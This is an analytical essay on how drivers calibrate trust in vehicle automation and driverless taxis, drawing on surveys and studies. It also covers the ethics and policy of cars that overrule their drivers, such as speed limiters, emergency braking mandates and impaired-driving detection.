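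### What each arrangement lets a driver learn

Haptic shared control lets drivers judge the automation at every bend, because they can feel the wheel weaken or pull the wrong way. They can learn from these small faults without waiting for a serious one. But opposing forces annoy people, whereas comments from participants in the study by George and colleagues suggested that subtle guidance matching their intentions increased their feeling of meaningful control. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because guidance that never opposes drivers feels best, but drivers learn least from it about where the machine would go wrong.

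A trial on real roads suggests that drivers judge a system by what they feel it doing. In 2016 the IIHS lent 54 of its employees up to three of four car models, which they drove for 33,584 miles in all. Afterwards they rated each assistance system on five statements, such as whether it was dependable, and the researchers combined the ratings into a trust score from −2 to +2. Lane-keeping assistance, which applies force to the steering wheel, scored lowest, at 0.20. Adaptive cruise control scored 0.67 and blind-spot assistance 0.98. Drivers complained that lane-keeping recognised lane markings inconsistently and steered in ways that felt wrong or uncomfortable.

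Drivers also distinguished between versions of the same technology. Adaptive cruise control scored 0.93 in an Infiniti but only 0.30 in a Honda, which many said changed speed late and harshly. This is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. But the researchers did not measure how often each system made mistakes, so they could not tell whether the low score for lane-keeping reflected good calibration or undertrust. The participants worked for a road safety organisation and had received a briefing on each system's limits, which few car buyers get.

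With traded control, the drive stays smooth until something goes wrong. A supervising driver can feel whether the car brakes gently, but cannot feel that it has failed to detect a parked van until the car needs to avoid it. People relax quickly in this role. *Handing Over the Keys* (Linehan, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Large and co-workers in which people spent half an hour a day for five days in a simulated automated car, as if commuting. They were generally willing to let the car take control and soon became absorbed in other things.

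The limits of driver support that acts only in emergencies are hidden in a different way, because a driver may go years without seeing it work. Linehan and colleagues tested this kind of support with 12 drivers in a full-size simulator, with one session in a normal car and another in a car that took evasive action when it detected danger. Interviews afterwards pointed to a loss of agency and confidence as a problem for designers, and to a preference for technology that adds to drivers' abilities and helps them learn. The group was small, but the point about confidence matters for calibration because, as Lee and See note, reliance also depends on how confident people are in themselves. A driver who starts to doubt their own skill may rely on the car more even if their trust in it has not changed.

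A driverless taxi gives its riders no way to correct it and little chance to learn how it works. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting automation: how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. A rider sees a little of the performance and must rely on the company, the regulator and the published crash record for the rest. Lee and See observe that people similarly trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. A regulator can also know things that riders cannot. A rider who had taken 50 smooth motorway trips with Waymo would have had little reason to expect California to order the company's cars off the motorway in November 2026.

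Poorly calibrated trust also has different consequences in a driverless taxi. A supervising driver who trusts the car too much stops watching, which makes a crash more likely. A rider who trusts the taxi too much may choose a worse service, but falling asleep doesn't make the ride more dangerous. People who trust the taxis too little keep driving themselves, and by Waymo's figures, average drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its taxis do.

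### Using a machine that people can adjust

People may be more willing to use a machine if they can change what it does. The clearest experiments come from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict American high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They offered participants a statistical model and told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts, and most had to choose between using the model and relying on their own judgement. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

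| What people could change | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

People were much more likely to use the model if they had some control over its forecasts, but the amount of control hardly mattered. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it. In a third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were, although everyone had the same model.

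Letting people adjust the forecasting model raised their opinion of it without making it more reliable. This did no harm in that task, where the model beat most people's judgement, but the same effect could be dangerous in a supervised car. If carmakers let drivers choose the following distance or the style of lane changes, drivers might trust the system more and watch it less, even though it is no better at detecting lorries.

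Surveys suggest that people want control in cars too. The American motoring organisation AAA (2020) found that 72% of Americans would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong, while 47% would feel safer knowing that it had passed rigorous tests. But taking over can make the ride less safe, because a frightened passenger who grabs the wheel can spoil a correct manoeuvre. The forecasting results suggest that a smaller form of control, such as choosing the route or asking for a gentler ride, might reassure people nearly as well. A taxi company could test this by offering these options to a random half of its new customers and comparing how many from each half come back.

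### Riders and everyone else

People who have ridden in driverless taxis trust them far more than people who haven't. In an August 2024 survey by the market research firm JD Power, 76% of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities that had such taxis and 20% of the general public who had never taken one. On an earlier JD Power confidence index, riders scored 67 out of 100 and non-riders scored 37.

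These gaps overstate the effect of taking a ride, because people who already trust the technology are more likely to try it. The difference between 34% and 20% is a little more informative, since neither group had taken a ride, but people in Phoenix or San Francisco may already have been keener on new technology. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would measure the effect better.

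Most people still have no experience of driverless cars on which to base their trust. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless taxi, and that most were sceptical of the taxis' safety. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that awareness has grown nationwide but confidence has not. According to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, 58% of Americans could define full automation correctly, up from 43% two years earlier, but the confidence index stayed at 39.

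Other surveys differ on the trend. AAA's *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern* found in 2025 that 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before. But the sample was 888 adults and the margin of error 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, so chance could account for much of the rise. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans were warming to the idea, though many did not want to give up the wheel completely. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

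The longest survey series comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on yearly national samples of about 2,000 drivers. Each year, drivers watched a video about the levels of automation, then said how far they would trust Levels 2 to 5 to make a crash less likely. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose and trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated taxis also fell, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, and 81% at Level 5.

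Public trust is therefore almost the reverse of the crash record, which shows a large benefit from Waymo's driverless taxis and no clear benefit from automation that a driver supervises. This doesn't quite prove that the drivers' trust is poorly calibrated, because they were judging whole levels of automation, including a Level 5 that nobody has built, and Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suspects that news coverage is part of the explanation, because people keep hearing about driverless taxis that pass stopped school buses or drive through police scenes. When a supervised car makes a mistake, its driver usually corrects it, so the mistake doesn't make the news.

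### Names and advertising

A product's name is often a buyer's first clue to what its designers intended. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in AAA's 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive without any supervision, though all three require it. AAA blames the names for wrongly suggesting that the cars drive themselves, according to the radio station KQAK. George and colleagues argue that selling supervised cars as capable of "autonomous driving" makes complacency more dangerous.

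AAA's figure shows that many people are mistaken, but not that the names caused the mistake. Some people might expect the same of a system called "lane and speed assistance". To measure the effect of a name, researchers would have to give drivers identical cars, call the system something different in each, and record how often the drivers looked away from the road. Names probably matter most before someone has used the system, or when they borrow a friend's car. Most of the Tesla owners in the interviews described earlier knew they had to supervise the system, but many still became less ready to intervene, so a more modest name would not have solved their problem.

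Owners also learn from sources that carmakers only partly control. In research on Tesla drivers for a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen found that they did not use the owner's manual and looked for information online. They may therefore see videos of faultless trips but miss the manual's warnings. Advertising can also mislead customers, and it can cost a company money in lawsuits. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged too much trust in Autopilot.

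The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Ensure Consistency in the Performance and Naming of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) recommends that similar systems behave alike and have similar names, which would help people who switch between cars. But the department's stated aim is to keep public trust high, and high trust is not always safe when a system needs constant supervision.

### Cars that converse

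Feng argues that a car that can hold a conversation gives the people inside at least three things to trust: its advice, its conversation and its driving. Because a single voice presents all three, people can easily lose track of which one they are trusting. After months of good route suggestions, a driver might start to trust the same voice when it announces a lane change, although good route suggestions are no evidence of good driving. Feng treats this as a possibility to investigate, since nobody has yet shown that it happens.

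Conversation could also restore trust too early. If a car brakes for no reason and then apologises gracefully, its owner may start relying on it again before engineers have fixed the fault. Wording can also change what people think they are allowed to do. "You can continue reading" gives permission in a way that a green light on the dashboard does not, and a slightly different phrase might imply more certainty than the system has. Good ratings do not show that people rely on the car sensibly. Feng mentions a study of passengers negotiating with a car, in which passengers gave favourable ratings but also tried to get round its refusal to speed.

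### Whether explanations help

An explanation improves calibration only if it makes drivers rely on the car more when the car can cope and less when it can't. Suppose a car can handle 990 of 1,000 situations, and its driver relies on it in 70% of those 990 and 40% of the other ten. Two kinds of explanation, with invented effects, illustrate the difference.

| | Reliance when the car can cope | Reliance when it cannot | Failures the driver is not ready for |
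|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 4 |
| A reassuring explanation | 90% | 60% | 6 |
| An informative explanation | 85% | 15% | 1.5 |

The reassuring explanation would score highest in a survey because it raises trust most. But it would also leave the driver unprepared for 50% more failures than no explanation would.

Dikmen showed people videos of driving with graphics laid over the road, as a windscreen display might, and found that they adjusted their trust better when the display gave information about the vehicle. Watching a video is much easier than supervising a car, however. Feng notes that "plausible wording can alter confidence without changing competence", and warns that people can rate information about a takeover more highly without becoming more aware of the road.

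The most useful explanations are probably the ones a driver can check. If the windscreen outlines every cyclist the car has detected, a driver who sees a cyclist without an outline knows the car has missed one. From a spoken message such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead", the driver learns that the car has detected one cyclist, but not whether it has missed another. Feng proposes testing conversational systems by varying the quality of their advice and of their driving separately, then recording which tasks people hand over and how closely they monitor the car. If drivers still watched the road after a month of good restaurant recommendations, that would be better evidence of calibrated trust than a trust rating.

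## When a car may overrule its driver

Explanations and warnings leave the decision with the driver, but other systems brake, hold back the accelerator or stop the engine from starting, whatever the driver wants at that moment. People who think automation should empower drivers rather than decide for them have to say what a car should do when its driver is drunk or speeding past a school. Even Shneiderman approves of breath-test ignition locks. Whether other exceptions are justified depends on how much choice the driver loses, whom the system protects and how often it is wrong.

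### A scale of interference

| What the car does | What the driver can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | Ignore the warning | A chime when the car exceeds the speed limit |
| Resists | Push past the resistance | An accelerator pedal that stiffens at the limit |
| Acts, but lets the driver cancel | Take back control, if there is time | Emergency braking that ends if the driver accelerates hard |
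| Acts, and does not let the driver cancel | Choose only within the car's limits | A fixed top speed |
| Refuses to start | Find another way to travel | A breath-test lock |

The scale ranks systems by how much choice the driver loses, not by how dangerous a mistake would be. A car that wrongly refuses to start prevents the journey but stays parked. A wrong emergency stop may last only two seconds, but a lorry could hit the car from behind. The power to cancel may also be of little use, since few people could judge and cancel an emergency stop in the last second before a collision.

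Whether the driver can switch the system off in advance is a separate matter. A chime that drivers can't silence may annoy them more than emergency braking that they could disable but never notice.

### Speed assistance in Europe

Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has needed intelligent speed assistance, which finds the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both. Carmakers can choose how it responds to speeding. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) explains that it may sound a warning, stiffen the accelerator pedal or limit acceleration, but that the driver can always override it. Drivers can also switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

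The system can only help if it has the right limit. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, found that an MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four (Hyde, 2026, *Speed limit warning fail*). Thatcham has called for changes to how such systems are tested (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*). The MG's result doesn't show how other models perform, but a driver who hears that many false warnings will soon stop listening to the correct ones.

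*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the EU's vehicle safety regulation, requires the European Commission to evaluate these systems by July 2027, including their error rate in real driving. The Commission also wants a ten-year freeze on safety standards for a new class of small electric cars. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) opposes this because such cars will mostly drive in cities, among pedestrians and cyclists. They would still need speed assistance and emergency braking, but not the improvements that later rules required of other cars.

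### The American braking mandate

Almost all new American cars already come with automatic emergency braking. In 2024 NHTSA set a tougher standard, which requires the system to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. Large carmakers have to comply by September 2029.

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change is still open for public comment. NHTSA says 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking for evidence on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

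Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects to the delay. The group calls it "particularly confounding" that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The comparison is only partly fair, because a family car needs affordable equipment that works on any dark road. But the delay also means that pedestrians will go without the better systems for longer.

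### Detecting impaired drivers

The most far-reaching plan targets drunk drivers. In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver, without the driver having to do anything, and then prevents or limits driving. The final rule was due in November 2024. NHTSA still had not formally proposed one by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media.

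NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, says no commercially available system detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. The agency adds that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Its own figures imply about 227 million, since Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year and the system would err on one in 1,000. Nearly all of these errors would affect sober drivers, and someone who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect about one wrongful refusal.

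Most of the drivers it stopped would also be sober. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the system caught 99.9% of these and wrongly stopped 0.1% of sober trips, the sober share of all the trips it stopped would be

227 / (227 + 127) ≈ 64%

To reduce that share to 10%, the system could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 16,000.

Breath-test locks for people convicted of drunk driving avoid much of this problem. If such a person would be drunk on 5% of their trips, a lock with the same accuracy would be wrong in only about 2% of its refusals. NHTSA considers these locks effective, but they require the driver to blow into a device, which the 2021 law was meant to avoid.

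Detecting impairment after the car has set off is harder still. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA reported that systems have difficulty distinguishing alcohol impairment from drowsiness and distraction. The difference matters because a distracted driver may only need a warning, while a drunk one needs to get off the road. NHTSA also warns that stopping a car in a traffic lane may have serious unintended consequences.

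Congress is divided over the requirement. In January the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking money for it, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In June, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), a House committee voted to withhold the money and let the government study the technology instead, but a committee vote does not change the law by itself.

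Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". MADD replies that the law does not authorise the government or anyone else to shut down a car remotely, track it or collect its data. This addresses the fear that officials could take control, but the car would still overrule its driver, and a sober person wrongly blocked from driving would be stranded.

### How often drivers switch systems off

Drivers turn off some systems much more often than others. Reagan and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Systems that prevent frontal crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-warning systems were on in only 51%. Lane systems interrupt ordinary driving, while emergency braking does not activate on most trips.

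Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) gives a more recent figure for safety technology in general. In a German study reported in AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto*, false alarms made drivers less willing to accept assistance. Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has promised to improve systems that irritate people into turning them off, according to McNamara's *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (2026).

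If one driver in five switches off speed assistance, the system may lose more than a fifth of its benefit, because people who like to speed have the most reason to disable it. If those drivers accounted for half of all speeding, the system could affect only the other half.

### Protecting others and protecting the driver

The usual starting point for deciding when to overrule someone is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may coerce someone in order to prevent harm to others, but not solely for that person's own good. A driver who risks only their own life therefore has a stronger claim to be left alone than one who endangers a cyclist.

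Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. Americans rejected a strong form of it in 1974, when many new cars would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. This mainly protected those people from the results of their own choice, and owners hated it. Congress banned the requirement within a year. Laws that fine people for not wearing a belt later became common, so the public seems to have objected more to being unable to start the car than to the aim of getting people to wear belts.

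Mill opposed restraining people for their own good, but he allowed an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, he thought others may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. Automatic emergency braking is similar, since hardly anyone wants to hit the lorry ahead. A drunk driver may be unable to judge the danger, so an alcohol lock that keeps the car from starting can be defended both as protection for others and as help that the driver would want when sober.

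Most interventions on the road protect several people at once, including any passengers. A child in the back seat has not agreed to the risk any more than a pedestrian has. But a system that only gives a lone driver repeated reminders to take a break on an empty road needs a better justification than one that prevents the driver from hitting a pedestrian.

### A speed limiter the driver cannot override

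A speed limiter in a town shows how these arguments work together. Suppose a driver is doing 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and a child steps into the road 28 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop just in time. At 60 km/h, it would still be moving at about 40 km/h when it reached the child. Speeding saves the driver a minute on a five-kilometre trip but puts most of the risk on the child, so the case for overruling the driver to prevent harm to others is strong.

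However, the driver may know something the car doesn't. They may be halfway past the slow lorry when an oncoming car appears, and need a burst of speed to get back in. Or they may be taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. On a ten-kilometre trip through town, though, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves at most two minutes, and a frightened driver going faster than usual is more likely to hit someone. An ambulance can also begin treatment on the way. But if no ambulance is available, those two minutes could matter.

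The driver may also simply know the correct limit. A car that wrongly applies a 50 km/h limit on a motorway could become an obstacle if it slows sharply. How sure the system needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. On average, intervening does more good than harm if

p > W / (H + W)

where p is the probability that the intervention is right, H is the harm it prevents when it is right, and W is the harm it does when it is wrong. If a mistake does a ninth as much harm as a correct intervention prevents, the system needs to be right only 10% of the time. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, it needs to be right 90% of the time. A mistaken chime does little harm at first, but repeated ones make people switch the system off, so even warnings need to be reasonably accurate.

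An override would help a driver who is rushing to hospital or whose car has misread a sign, but someone late for work could use it just as easily. Suppose only five in every 1,000 overrides involve a real emergency. A system that drivers can override just by pushing the pedal harder would also permit the other 995. Designers can discourage casual use by limiting each override to, say, 30 seconds, or by recording it so that the driver has to justify it if the police ask. Recording leaves the decision with the driver and holds them accountable for it, but it also creates data about where and how people drive.

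For most drivers, resistance with a limited override therefore seems easier to justify than a limiter they cannot override, at least while cars still misread signs. A limiter seems easier to justify for people with a record of dangerous driving. *The latest 'solution' to reckless driving could limit freedom* (Fix, 2026) reports that New York's governor has signed a law requiring speed limiters for certain repeat speeders, with a threshold of 16 violations. Fix asks why someone that dangerous may drive at all, and worries that the state will lower the threshold. One answer to the question is that a limiter removes only the freedom the person has misused, while a driving ban may lead to the loss of their job and works only if they obey it. The worry about the threshold is reasonable, because fewer violations are weaker evidence of danger.

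Limits on top speed raise fewer objections. Rzeczpospolita notes that some carmakers permanently limit how fast their cars can go. Volvo, for instance, has limited its new cars to 180 km/h since 2020. Drivers cannot override the limit, but they would almost never have a lawful reason to.

### Who sets the car's priorities

A car that makes its own manoeuvres also has to divide risk between people. When it passes between a lorry and a cyclist, it can move slightly closer to either one. Suppose moving towards the cyclist reduces the passenger's chance of serious injury from four in ten million to three, but raises the cyclist's from two in ten million to five. The combined risk then rises from six in ten million to eight.

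In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a control that lets a car's owner choose how much weight the car gives to the people inside. Its settings run from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. The owner, rather than the manufacturer, would make this moral decision and could be held responsible for it.

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply that free choice could leave everyone worse off. The table illustrates their argument with invented figures for one person's yearly risk of death, in millionths.

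| | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| This person's car minimises total harm | 10 | 16 |
| This person's car protects them | 8 | 13 |

Each person is safer in a selfish car, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses a selfish car, each person faces a risk of 13, compared with 10 if all cars were impartial. A law requiring impartial cars would therefore make all of them safer. This argument depends on the risks following this pattern, and it works less well for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no car settings to choose. They would have even more reason to want a common rule.

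Such a law might be unpopular. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. They also disliked a legal requirement and said it would make them less likely to buy such a car. If the rule kept people in more dangerous manual cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. But the dilemmas were imagined, and buyers may give little thought to such rare events when they choose a real car.

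The German government's ethics commission (2017) took some choices away from both owners and makers. Its report on automated and connected driving puts human life above property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, it forbids choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another. It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justified, but that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Software that counts expected injuries comes close to offsetting victims, so the line between what the report accepts and what it forbids is hard to draw.

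The European Commission's expert group (2020), which included Bonnefon and Santoni de Sio, moved the discussion away from rare dilemmas. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, recommends that policymakers consider how cars distribute risk across ordinary driving. It suggests that cars could give extra protection to cyclists and pedestrians, who are more vulnerable than people in cars. In the example of the lorry and the cyclist, a regulator could set a minimum passing distance instead of deciding in advance whom a car should hit.

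Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) later turned similar principles into software. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* describes a planner that weighs the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person and how equally the risk is spread, and applies a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Somebody still has to choose how much weight each consideration gets, as with Suryana's scores for the passenger, cyclist and lawmaker.

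Owners have a good claim to choose settings that affect mainly themselves, such as the route, a gentler ride or a longer following distance. They have a much weaker claim to reduce their own risk by increasing a cyclist's. Carmakers know the most about what their software can do, but they want to please their customers, who don't include the cyclist. Lawmakers are better placed to limit the risk to people outside the car, if they publish the rules and test cars against them. Such limits still leave room for carmakers to compete and for owners to choose their settings.

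### Driving as a skill and a freedom

So far, the driver's freedom has mattered mainly for getting somewhere or responding to something the car has missed. Matthew Crawford, an American philosopher and mechanic, thinks driving is also valuable in itself. In *Why We Drive* (2020), he describes it as a bodily skill that people improve through practice. Drivers at a busy junction without signals also have to read each other's intentions and give way by mutual agreement, which he sees as a small form of self-government. He distrusts technology companies that want to manage driving from outside and collect data about it.

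Crawford also argues that cars which insulate people from the road make them less attentive, and that designers then use this inattention to justify more automation. The studies of supervised driving support the first claim. But they aren't a reason to leave out emergency braking, which prevents crashes without giving drivers an obvious reason to relax.

His argument explains what someone may lose in a driverless taxi even if it takes them where they want to go. It applies less to a commuter in a traffic jam or a person who cannot drive at all. Driving on a public road also puts strangers at risk, unlike most skilled hobbies.

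To defend a right to drive on ordinary roads, Crawford's supporters therefore need to show not only that driving is enjoyable, but also that its value would be lost on a racetrack or a quiet road set aside for it, and that people can drive without imposing much more risk on others than a machine would. Driver support makes the last point easier to show. A person who accepts emergency braking, a speed limiter and a breath test still does nearly all of the driving.

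### Restricting human driving

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless vehicles put other people at less risk than human drivers do. A sober driver would then be more dangerous than the machine, just as a drunk driver is now more dangerous than a sober one, and few people think a drunk driver's enjoyment outweighs the danger to others.

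Crash figures give some support to comparing an ordinary driver with a drunk one. Waymo estimates that average human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its taxis. NHTSA has estimated that a driver at the American legal limit for alcohol is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. These ratios count different kinds of crashes. Waymo's human average also includes drunk drivers, so a sober, careful driver would compare better with its taxis.

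The absolute difference looks smaller. Someone with the average crash rate who drove 13,000 miles a year on those streets would be involved in about one more injury crash every 25 years than Waymo's taxis would over the same distance. Society permits many activities that pose a small risk to others. But a city has to consider the total, and a million such drivers would have about 40,000 more of these crashes a year.

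A drunk driver can also avoid the danger by not drinking or by letting someone else drive. A sober driver in a small town without driverless taxis has no comparable alternative. Supporters of a ban on human driving would have to show that machines are safer than sober people with good driver support, on the roads and in the weather the ban would cover. They would also have to show that everyone who depends on a car could find and afford a replacement, including when a regulator suspends a fleet, as California did on its motorways.

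Milder measures might achieve much of the same benefit. Nyholm and Smids (2020), in *Automated cars meet human drivers*, suggest that as automated cars become safer, people who want to keep driving may have a duty to take extra precautions, such as using alcohol locks and speed limiters. A government could also begin with the most dangerous circumstances, for example by requiring automation for people with repeated convictions, or by closing a crowded city centre to manual driving at night while leaving country roads open. Insurers might discourage manual driving before any law does, by charging more for it.

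The German ethics commission thought that introducing automated systems could be ethically required if they reduced harm. But it considered a legal obligation to use fully automated transport questionable if this made people submit to technological imperatives, and it objected to reducing a person to a mere element in a network. These objections do not rule out every restriction. Closing a city centre to drivers still leaves people free to walk, cycle or drive elsewhere, although a general ban on driving would leave them fewer ways to refuse automated transport.
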